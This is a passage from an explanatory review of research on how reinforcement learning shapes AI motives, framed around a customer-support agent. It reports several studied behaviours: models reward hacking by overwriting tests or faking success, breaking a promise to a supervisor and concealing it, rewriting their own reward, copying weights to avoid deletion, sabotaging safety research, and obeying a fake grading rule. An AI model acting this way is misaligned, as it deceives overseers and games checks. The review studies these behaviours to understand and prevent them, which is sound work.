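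Mei and Osband propose a less drastic change. Their method weights each action's contribution according to its advantage and how surprising the action is. Rare bad actions then count for very little, so they no longer make the second-best action look good. In the bandit problems, their agents escaped corners much faster.

They also tested their method on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between one and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the longer the wrong training had lasted, the more errors the network made at the end, but with their method the length made almost no difference. This experiment is the closest of these to retraining the support agent, although the network learned its wrong answers from labelled examples and not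 from a reward.

### More than one situation

The digit network also differs from a bandit because it uses the same weights for every image. A language model likewise uses the same weights for every ticket, so training it on one ticket changes how it handles others. This can speed up correction. If the agent learns to trace faults in billing tickets, it may start to trace them in login tickets too, even if the new training includes no login tickets.

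An uneven mix of training situations can also slow correction. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses an agent that faces two situations calling for different actions. If the agent trains equally on both, it learns to tell them apart. If one is more common in training, the agent can use that situation's action in both for a long time, even though it would earn more reward by telling them apart. If most of the support desk's tickets are password resets, for which a quick standard reply is right, the policy could keep sending that reply to hard tickets during new training on the whole queue, even though the reward penalises it there.

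Shared weights can also make a remedy fail. Mei and Osband give a counterexample to their own method in which one parameter controls how often an agent takes an action in two equally common situations. The action gains 10 in one and loses 100 in the other. Ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the action, but the extreme form of their method, which ignores actions that do worse than average, settles on taking it one time in eleven.

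Some evidence suggests that language models select among ready-made strategies much as a bandit selects among actions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for GRPO and two related methods, and finds that all three amplify whichever strategy has an advantage in the current model. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often improves a model mainly by selecting strategies it learned in pretraining. But the model doesn't have to settle on one strategy, since training can direct different problems to different strategies. A retrained support agent might trace faults in tickets that resemble the new training examples and still send the stock reply to the rest. Researchers are starting to measure these selection pressures directly, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for identifying which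 ones make a given trait more common during training.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model that gets worse in one situation when it is corrected in another. They fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labeled A only. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. This happened because training had made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions labeled B.

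They designed this model to fail, so it does not show how often ordinary models behave like this. They got similar results with larger models, and when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

In another version, the labels were years. Training the model on tasks from 2025 improved it on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. When the researchers then trained it on tasks from 2026, it improved on those but still did badly on tasks from 2027. If a company retrained such an agent every January on the previous year's tickets, the agent would still fail on the new year's tickets.

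## What a policy may have learned, and how to tell

By 1 March the support agent had sent the stock reply to thousands of hard tickets, and nearly all of those replies had earned a reward of 1. The developers could read the whole record and still not know why the agent sends it. Training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action, and in a language model, unlike in an agent made of a few logits, that could be any of several quite different things.

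### Three ways to earn the same reward

The agent may have learned a set of narrow heuristics, each tied to a particular situation, which it uses regardless of what the grader now rewards. For example, it might send the stock reply when a customer describes an intermittent fault, or mark a ticket as a duplicate when it comes with a long log file. Each heuristic earned reward in the situation where it applied, and the agent doesn't need to know what they have in common.

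The agent may instead have learned to pursue closed tickets for their own sake, by any means that works. Closed tickets are then a valued proxy for it, as the closing rate is for Luis.

The policy may instead be reward-seeking, meaning it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a policy closes tickets early because it has worked out that the grader checks closing times, much as Nadia closed them early because she knew about the bonus.

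Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can do either without the other. An AI that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points was hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it could hard-code the expected answers but solves the task properly because it thinks a grader would catch the trick. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model is seeking reward just from a record of whether it hacked.

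### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to work out which motives training is likely to favour. They start from cognitive patterns, computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does, and one way to write this is

influence = KL(π without the pattern ‖ π)

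KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If removing a pattern would cut the support agent's early closures of hard tickets from 90% to 2%, the pattern's influence on those tickets is about 2.2. If removing it changed nothing on password resets, its influence there would be zero. Mallen and Shlegeris mean the formula only as an illustration, since there is no agreed way to remove a pattern cleanly.

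A pattern does well in training if it leads to actions that increase its own influence. Mallen and Shlegeris use a diagram of causes to work out which patterns do this. A coding agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a second AI that rates the work. The test results and the score together make up the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when the developers deploy the agent. To predict how a motive would fare, one can find its goal on the diagram and check whether an agent pursuing that goal would also raise the reward.

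Whether training reinforces a motive sometimes depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will do that, which doesn't affect the reward used in training, so the motive isn't reinforced. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training reinforces the motive as much as it would reinforce wanting the reward itself.

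In the simplest version of the model, three groups of motives do equally well. Fitness-seekers pursue influence after training, or a close cause of it, and reward-seekers are the main example. Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power, so for now they seek reward as a means to it. Kludges, as Mallen and Shlegeris call them, are mixtures of motives that happen to add up to high reward. One part of a kludge might care about passing tests, another might care about pleasing the reward model, and a third might follow a fixed rule when a certain cue appears.

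The kludges include both narrow heuristics and valued proxies. In the model, these differ in degree, because a motive can aim at a distant result or at a feature of the action itself, and it can operate everywhere or only in certain contexts. A single proxy seldom earns the highest reward alone. For instance, an agent that cares only about passing correct tests earns less reward than one that also passes the faulty tests. Schemers would look like reward-seekers for as long as they expected a grader's approval to help them.

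Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that highly piecemeal kludges will last, because an agent that relies on them has no trick ready for a new kind of task. If the agent has some idea of what would score well, training strengthens the motive that led it to act on that idea, and this motive is useful on the next new task too. They compare this to language models learning general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. But they also think it quite plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one motive for each kind might be enough.

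Which motives a policy learns depends on the model's tendencies before training as well as on how well each motive scores, because training stops long before it finds the best possible behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris compare these starting tendencies to the prior in Bayesian reasoning, the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. They think many current models finish training without some hacks that would have scored well, simply because the models never tried them.

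Other considerations favour different kinds of policy. A single general motive may take up less of a network than many special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Special tricks are faster because the agent needn't reason about the grader each time, which favours kludges. There may be many possible schemers, since a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect fewer of them. A schemer needs extra computation to stop seeking reward when that no longer serves its goal. If the occasion never arises in training, this computation may disappear, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

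All these motives are ways of predicting what an AI will do. Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that the AI's weights contain any part that looks like a motive or a belief.

### What each would do on 2 March

Suppose the company now rewards fixes that the customer confirms, and the agent has somehow found this out before any further training. The possible motives, which looked the same on 28 February, now lead to different behaviour.

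| Situation | Narrow heuristics | Closed tickets as a valued proxy | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard ticket like last month's arrives | Sends the stock reply | Closes the ticket early | Traces the fault |
| The software stops letting the stock reply close a ticket | Sends it anyway | Finds another way to close the ticket | Traces the fault |
| The agent moves to repairing the company's software | Has no trick that fits, so the old behaviour disappears | Closes bug reports without repairing anything | Looks for what the new grader checks |

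A policy that learned narrow heuristics keeps gaming the metric wherever the old triggers recur, but not elsewhere. This case best fits the claim that retiring a metric leaves a trained agent unchanged. A policy that learned to value the proxy itself is worse for the company, because it can pursue the proxy in work it was never trained on. A policy that learned to seek reward gives up the old metric as quickly as Nadia does, and for much the same reason. Its weights are the same as the day before, but its behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

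A reward-seeker can respond to the change only if it has information about it. Without that information, it is in Owen's position and will keep closing tickets early, so the developers could easily mistake it for an agent full of heuristics.

The model can also make the same kind of mistake as Hana, who sincerely thought that quick closures were good service. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an agent that wants to do what its developers intend and loses reward because it refuses to write in the answer that a faulty test expects. Training might teach the agent to want such answers, or it might leave the agent's aim unchanged and teach it the false belief that the developers want them. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but only the agent with the false belief would stop once the developers convinced it that they don't want these answers.

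A reward-seeker's behavior is harder to predict if the company retires the metric and puts nothing in its place, because the agent would be seeking approval from a grader that doesn't exist. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act as though it might still be in training, so it could keep closing tickets early. An employee without a bonus still has a salary and perhaps a conscience, and either might be enough reason to trace the fault.

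### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

The obvious way to look for reward-seeking, telling a model that its grader has changed and watching what it does, often fails. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a capable model may not believe the announcement, or may recognise it as a test. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. In another, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

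Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore define reward-seeking by how the model would behave if that belief were different. They change the belief and measure how much the behaviour changes.

The researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model believes the grader rewards. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook passages, set in a world where some invented fact is true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

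The first experiments used three choices of coding style that have no right answer. One was whether to build a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

Early attempts with one belief at a time went wrong. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

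Højmark and colleagues' solution was to make two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the documents for the other, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate(comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − rate(comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

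The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with users, and zero for one that ignores both.

When they average over different choices and tasks, they use differences in log-odds instead of percentages, because the percentage can't rise much for a habit that is already very common or fall much for one that is already very rare. Rises from 1% to 9% and from 50% to 58% are both eight points, but the first multiplies the odds nearly tenfold and the second increases them by less than half.

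They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve the capabilities of its reasoning model o3, without safety training. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. With six pairs of authorities, three choices of style and two directions, they made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

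On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whichever authority it was set against. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on one set of tasks involving a promise. On two other sets it was smaller, and for some pairs of authorities it was uncertain or slightly negative. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the results differed between sets.

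A later experiment tests a more important choice, between finishing a task and being honest. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps what the grader and the leadership want. In the test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model then needs that tool to finish the job.

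| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's output sometimes included reasons for its actions. In one attempt, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the output noted that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure, and then that graders usually check whether the tests pass. The model then made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early and a large one late.

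### Checking the measurement

To check that their method didn't always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose motives they had chosen. They fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader before they fine-tuned it. That is plausible, but it means the check was weakest on the comparison between grader and user, which matters most to a customer.

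They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack on coding tasks by tampering with the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already reported that gpt-oss-120b seemed to learn hacking more thoroughly than Kimi did, which fits its larger increase. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the hacking models' greater attention to the grader's preferred Python style suggests that they had learned more than specific ways to tamper with tests.

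The main result comes from short tasks and a single training run of one family of models. The method also needed much adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the model did not absorb the beliefs in the documents. When vigji did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, the reason may have been that Olmo had not become a reward-seeker, or that it had not absorbed the beliefs. If the result holds, reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in some training runs and not in others.

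A different approach is to look inside the model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents coding environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This test is close to Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of influence, which is based on what changes when a pattern is removed, and it requires no false documents. However, a model can take a grader into account without having the grader's approval as its goal.

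### How close this comes to a devaluation test

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues has the same logic as the devaluation test. The models receive new information about the grader, then act without any reward that could teach them which action now earns it. A model running on narrow heuristics should behave the same in both copies, just as an overtrained rat presses a lever as much as before for food it no longer wants.

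The documents, though, change what earns the grader's approval without changing the value of that approval. This is similar to a rat learning that the pellets now come from a different lever. It is arguably the better comparison for a retired metric, because the support staff still want money on 2 March and have only learned that quick closures no longer earn it.

A more important difference between the style experiments and the support desk is that nobody had trained o3 to use comprehensions and then stopped rewarding them, so the model had no old trick to give up. The experiments showed that a belief about the grader can start a behaviour, but not that it can end one, which premise 2 would require if applied to models.

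The promise-breaking test comes closer to that. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate near 87%. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the rate, while documents saying that it rewards honesty lowered it to 9%. This looks very much like an agent dropping a practice when told that it is no longer rewarded. Some of the drop may have come from the documents' repeated mentions of honesty, since both sets pushed promise-breaking well below its starting rate at the early checkpoint. But both sets also discussed honesty at the late checkpoint, and only the set saying that the grader rewards honesty produced the large drop there.

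The remaining 9% could come from a narrow heuristic, or from attempts in which the model failed to recall what it had read. Højmark and colleagues found that models often didn't bring up the new facts during a task, even if they could state them when asked.

The models also learned the news in an unusual way, through fine-tuning on some 20 million tokens of documents. Unlike a memo in the agent's instructions, fine-tuning changes the weights. Højmark and colleagues assume that it altered the intended beliefs and little else, but they didn't check this across a wide range of other tasks. A company couldn't count on one paragraph of instructions to have the same effect, particularly if the agent suspected a test.

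### A toolkit of tricks

In other work from 2026, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, possibly the same versions that Højmark and colleagues tested, on a wide range of coding tasks with flawed graders. Both models discovered hacks without first being given documents about hacking. They overwrote the tests, or read the expected answers from a file and printed them. In one set of tasks, the researchers had made the tests impossible to edit, so gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

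Some of this carried over to unfamiliar tasks, where the trained models tried to hack much more often than the originals did, and succeeded more often. In one of these tasks, the model could finish a long calculation quickly by taking more processors than it was allowed. As training went on, gpt-oss-120b cheated more on this task, mostly by doing the calculation before the clock started, a hack the researchers hadn't expected.

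If the models had a strong general preference for reward, their scores should have risen wherever reward was available, and that didn't happen. In a maze task, the models could have found the file containing the reward function and easily exploited it. They did exploit it the few times they found it, but they rarely looked. On other tasks, they tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up. The researchers' best guess is that training had taught the models a variety of hacks and given them a mild preference for using them.

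There are several reasons for caution. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, so the models may have had nothing to learn but tricks that work on software. The training may also have been too short, and a small penalty for long answers could have discouraged the models from exploring.

Partway through training, the researchers also began telling the models that they must never reward hack under any circumstances. Hacking and reward both dropped but soon recovered, and the warning never appeared in the models' reasoning. The initial drop means that the policy was still sensitive to instructions. But the grader still rewarded hacking, so attempts that ignored the warning scored higher than those that heeded it, and training reinforced ignoring it. The same thing would happen on the support desk if the company sent the agent the memo but kept rewarding it for quick closures.

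These results need not conflict with the 86-point gap, because the two experiments test different abilities. In the contrastive experiment, documents have already supplied the grader's preference, and the model only has to act on it. In the maze, the model has to take the initiative to find out what the grader rewards. A model could reliably act on a preference it has been given but hardly ever look for one, like an employee who follows every bonus scheme the manager explains but never reads the staff handbook. Such an agent would drop the old metric if someone clearly told it about the change, but it might never discover the change by itself.

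### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Whether a model learns tricks or a general motive may depend on how many kinds of task it trains on. Suppose the support agent's developers run 10,000 rollouts. If all of them are tickets with intermittent faults, training can strengthen a trick for intermittent faults 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of work, training can strengthen a trick that works for only one kind at most 100 times. But the thought "what does the grader check here?" could be strengthened in all 10,000, if what the agent learns about graders in one kind of work carries over to the others.

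*Physics of RL* presents a toy model that divides rollouts into those in which the policy reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't, with a separate skill level for each kind on each task. The policy gets better at whichever kind it produces more often, and either kind could eventually reach a perfect score. Training makes reasoning about reward more common for as long as rollouts with it score higher than rollouts without it.

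Training on a single task can favor reasoning about reward over learning the task directly in two cases. In the first, reasoning about reward scores better from the start, and the direct approach doesn't improve quickly enough to catch up. In the second, the two start with equal scores, but reasoning about reward improves much faster. If neither is true, the model learns the task directly, without reasoning about the grader.

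Adding tasks changes this through transfer, the extent to which practice at one task helps with another. If skill at satisfying graders transfers well and task-specific tricks don't, each new task speeds up learning of that skill more than learning of the tricks. The rarer reasoning about graders is at the start, the more tasks it needs before it takes over. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of tasks required by about the same factor. The general result was the same when tasks differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another.

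The conclusion assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. The toy model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a policy that thinks about the grader first, which *Physics of RL* concedes is probably unrealistic. It also ignores the computation that thinking takes, which is wasted when an agent that has sent the same stock reply 5,000 times works out again that the grader would like it.

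Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research hope to use their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to test verbal arguments like these against quantities that researchers can measure and compare. They report that experiments on several training pipelines confirmed the framework.

Some evidence suggests that the growth of a behaviour can be predicted in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation, inspired by population genetics, that forecasts how a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning, based on how common it is beforehand and how much better it scores than the alternatives. After fitting the equation's one constant on a single run, Beam's developers predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between forecast and result. They could also predict whether a given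 misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using measurements taken before the first training step. Developers could try the same with reward-seeking, by counting how often a model reasons about its grader at the start and comparing the scores of attempts in which it does with those in which it doesn't.

There is little evidence so far on the effect of task variety itself. Reward-seeking rose during o3's training, but nobody has reported repeating that run with fewer kinds of task. The models that learned to hack trained on a fairly wide range of tasks and still learned something closer to a toolkit of specific hacks, perhaps because software tasks don't vary much. A direct test would train copies of one model on five, fifty and five hundred kinds of task, with the same number of rollouts, and measure the grader gap in each copy.

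### Following whichever grader comes next

A reward-seeking agent drops a retired metric without retraining, which the company may welcome, but it takes up the next one just as readily. If the company now rewards fixes that customers confirm, the agent may notice that many customers will confirm anything if it asks them three times. It could think of this trick as soon as the metric changes, whereas an agent running on heuristics would have to stumble on it and practise it over many rollouts.

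A policy may try to satisfy a grader that isn't real. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but included in the prompt what looked like a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On the support desk, a customer might be able to steer the agent by pasting in a fake grading rule.

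Meinke, who supervised that work and thinks models are now fairly consistently reward-seeking, gives a more serious example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded them for breaking into Hugging Face, so they must have done it by pursuing a high score in a new situation. A fixed trick learned in training would have been less likely to lead to the break-in.

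More training may not remove the motive to seek reward. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its grader rewards gets full marks, so training doesn't penalise it. If the developers catch it misbehaving in one setting and train against that, it may learn only that graders check that setting. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test" to expose such a model, in which the developers credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A plain reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer, or any other model that puts staying in use above its current score, has reason to refuse, and so does a model that aims to do its job properly.

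## Cases in which rewarded behaviour outlasted or outran its reward

The o3 experiments changed what a model believed about its grader, but they did not stop rewarding a trick the model had already learned. The argument about the support agent concerns a trick that continues after its reward has ended, and almost no studies have tested for that directly. In most of the well-known cases of stubborn behaviour in AI models, a trick that earned reward in one situation spread to others where it had never earned any. In a smaller number, unwanted behaviour survived later training that should have removed it.

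### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training to encourage the style of "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor.

OpenAI first noticed the goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. By GPT-5.4 there were many more, and OpenAI found that most came from the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

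OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher, which nobody had intended.

The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but ChatGPT also mentioned them to people who had never chosen that personality. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. It had applied the reward only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin tripled from 1% to 3%, the share elsewhere might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%, which no single user would notice. Under softmax, raising an action's logit by the same amount in two situations multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor in both, if the action stays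 rare. The near-equal rise is therefore what one would expect if training had changed something that both situations share.

OpenAI also reused its models' outputs as training data. A rewarded answer that mentioned a goblin could become a fine-tuning example, which made the model more likely to produce similar answers, some of which could also become examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

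In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. They may have fallen because OpenAI had removed the prompt that made goblins most likely, which is a simpler explanation than the habit ending with its reward. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned only as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights.

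Mentions of goblins rose again when GPT-5.5 came out, although that model never had the Nerdy personality. This is not a clean test of whether the habit outlasts the removal of its reward, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. The model may have received the same reward during training, and its fine-tuning data certainly contained goblins.

OpenAI has since dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a later model does not mention goblins, it will be hard to know which change was responsible.

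### How few examples it takes

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured how easily a trick can pass from one model to another through reused outputs. They gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 using each number once. The puzzle was in one file and the test that checked the answer was in another. The model could edit both, so it could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer. The training reward depended only on whether the test passed, but the researchers could always identify hacks by checking the arithmetic.

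Researchers first collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini to use as examples for smaller models. Following common practice, they kept only the attempts that passed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599, or fewer than 200, were hacks in which o4-mini had rewritten the test when it could not find a solution.

Without fine-tuning on examples that contained hacks, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, several of the others learned to hack too, some within 100 steps. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its attempts. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked, and it solved more puzzles than under any other condition they tried.

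As in the bandit model, training can reinforce only behaviour that a model already produces, and a few examples may be enough to make it hack occasionally. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, even after fine-tuning on the same data, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The examples also affected which trick the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without any examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

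On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B could not rewrite the test, so it cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests instead. Cheating accounted for 3% of the solutions that passed those tests before any of this training and 38% afterwards. These figures are approximate because a second language model judged what counted as cheating, and it agreed with human judges only moderately to substantially. But learning only to overwrite one file would not explain the increase in copying.

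Hacking earned full reward throughout the main experiments, so they do not show a trick outlasting its reward. They do suggest how a company could reintroduce a trick. Suppose the support desk replaces its agent on 2 March and trains the new one on last year's tickets that closed within a day. The new agent has never been rewarded for a stock reply, but its training data will include thousands of them as examples of good work. If its reward has a similar flaw, it will probably find the trick much sooner than the first agent did.

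### From hacking to other misconduct

Models that learn to game one task sometimes go on to misbehave in quite different ways. Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an early case, summarised in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that set its reward.

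Nobody had trained the model on this last task, but it rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also hid what it had done. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never tried to rewrite its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic stresses that the set-up was artificial. The researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private space to plan in.

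*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect from fine-tuning on 1,073 examples of harmless cheating. In these examples, a user asks for something like a poem or an email and explains how they will score it, and the assistant writes a poor one that scores well. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat in 94% of chess games against a computer opponent. It also sometimes said AIs should rule over humans, or tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

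MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found emergent misalignment after training a model on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. They first told the model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents like those in the o3 experiments, and then rewarded it for passing tests that it could hack. The model learned to hack, but it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage AI safety research, none of which the training had rewarded.

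Three remedies worked: preventing the model from hacking, making its safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. For inoculation prompting, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to hack, but it did not develop the other misconduct. The usual explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules if it hacks against its instructions, but not if it hacks with permission.

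Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on their puzzles. They told Qwen2.5-7B to exploit the loophole during training, and when they left the instruction out afterwards, the hacking itself nearly disappeared. The model had apparently learned to hack when told to rather than by default. However, it also became worse at solving the puzzles honestly and only partly recovered.

### The reproductions

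Other researchers could not inspect Anthropic's training methods or model weights, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, repeated the experiment with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When their prompts included hints about the hacks, all four models learned to hack under most training settings, but the misconduct that followed was much less consistent.

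One of their tests casts the model as an assistant at a trading firm. The model learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation. Two copies of Olmo 7B, which had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents and differed only in the random seed used in training, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. Two copies of the larger Olmo 32B did so in 25% and 15%. The same models seldom misbehaved on other tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly changed when it learned to hack from hints, and it became less misaligned in a set-up that combined hints with documents.

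Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, and the versions whose prompts permitted or encouraged hacking had the highest rates of misconduct on two tests. But they trained only one copy with each prompt, and the two copies that differed only in their seed show how much results can vary by chance.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They ran each version of the experiment four or five times. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but those that learned to hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked.

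Jose and Stastny then tried to deliver the same message before training began, by fine-tuning Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers favoured hacking, even when challenged, so the documents seemed to have changed its beliefs. Yet when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been fine-tuned on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

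This is a reason for caution about the method Højmark and colleagues used to look for reward-seeking, which also relies on synthetic documents. Jose and Stastny had more success with a new idea than with one that contradicted what the model had already learned. When their documents linked hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack acquired that preference. The concern may therefore not fully apply to Højmark and colleagues' method, because a grader's taste in Python style is probably closer to a new idea.

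It is still unclear why some models develop emergent misalignment and others don't. The Kimi and gpt-oss models that learned a set of coding hacks showed almost none. Taylor and colleagues found none in GPT-4.1 when they fine-tuned it on coding hacks alone, which suggests that hacking has to cover many kinds of task to cause emergent misalignment. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained on coding tasks, and their model misbehaved widely.

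In all of these experiments, hacking earned reward until training ended and testing began. They therefore show how widely a flawed reward can affect behaviour, but not how long the effects last. At the support desk, an agent that spent a year closing unsolved tickets might not only still send stock replies on 2 March, but also be more willing to mislead its supervisors. Ending the bonus for quick closures does not correct that willingness.

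### Misconduct that survived later training

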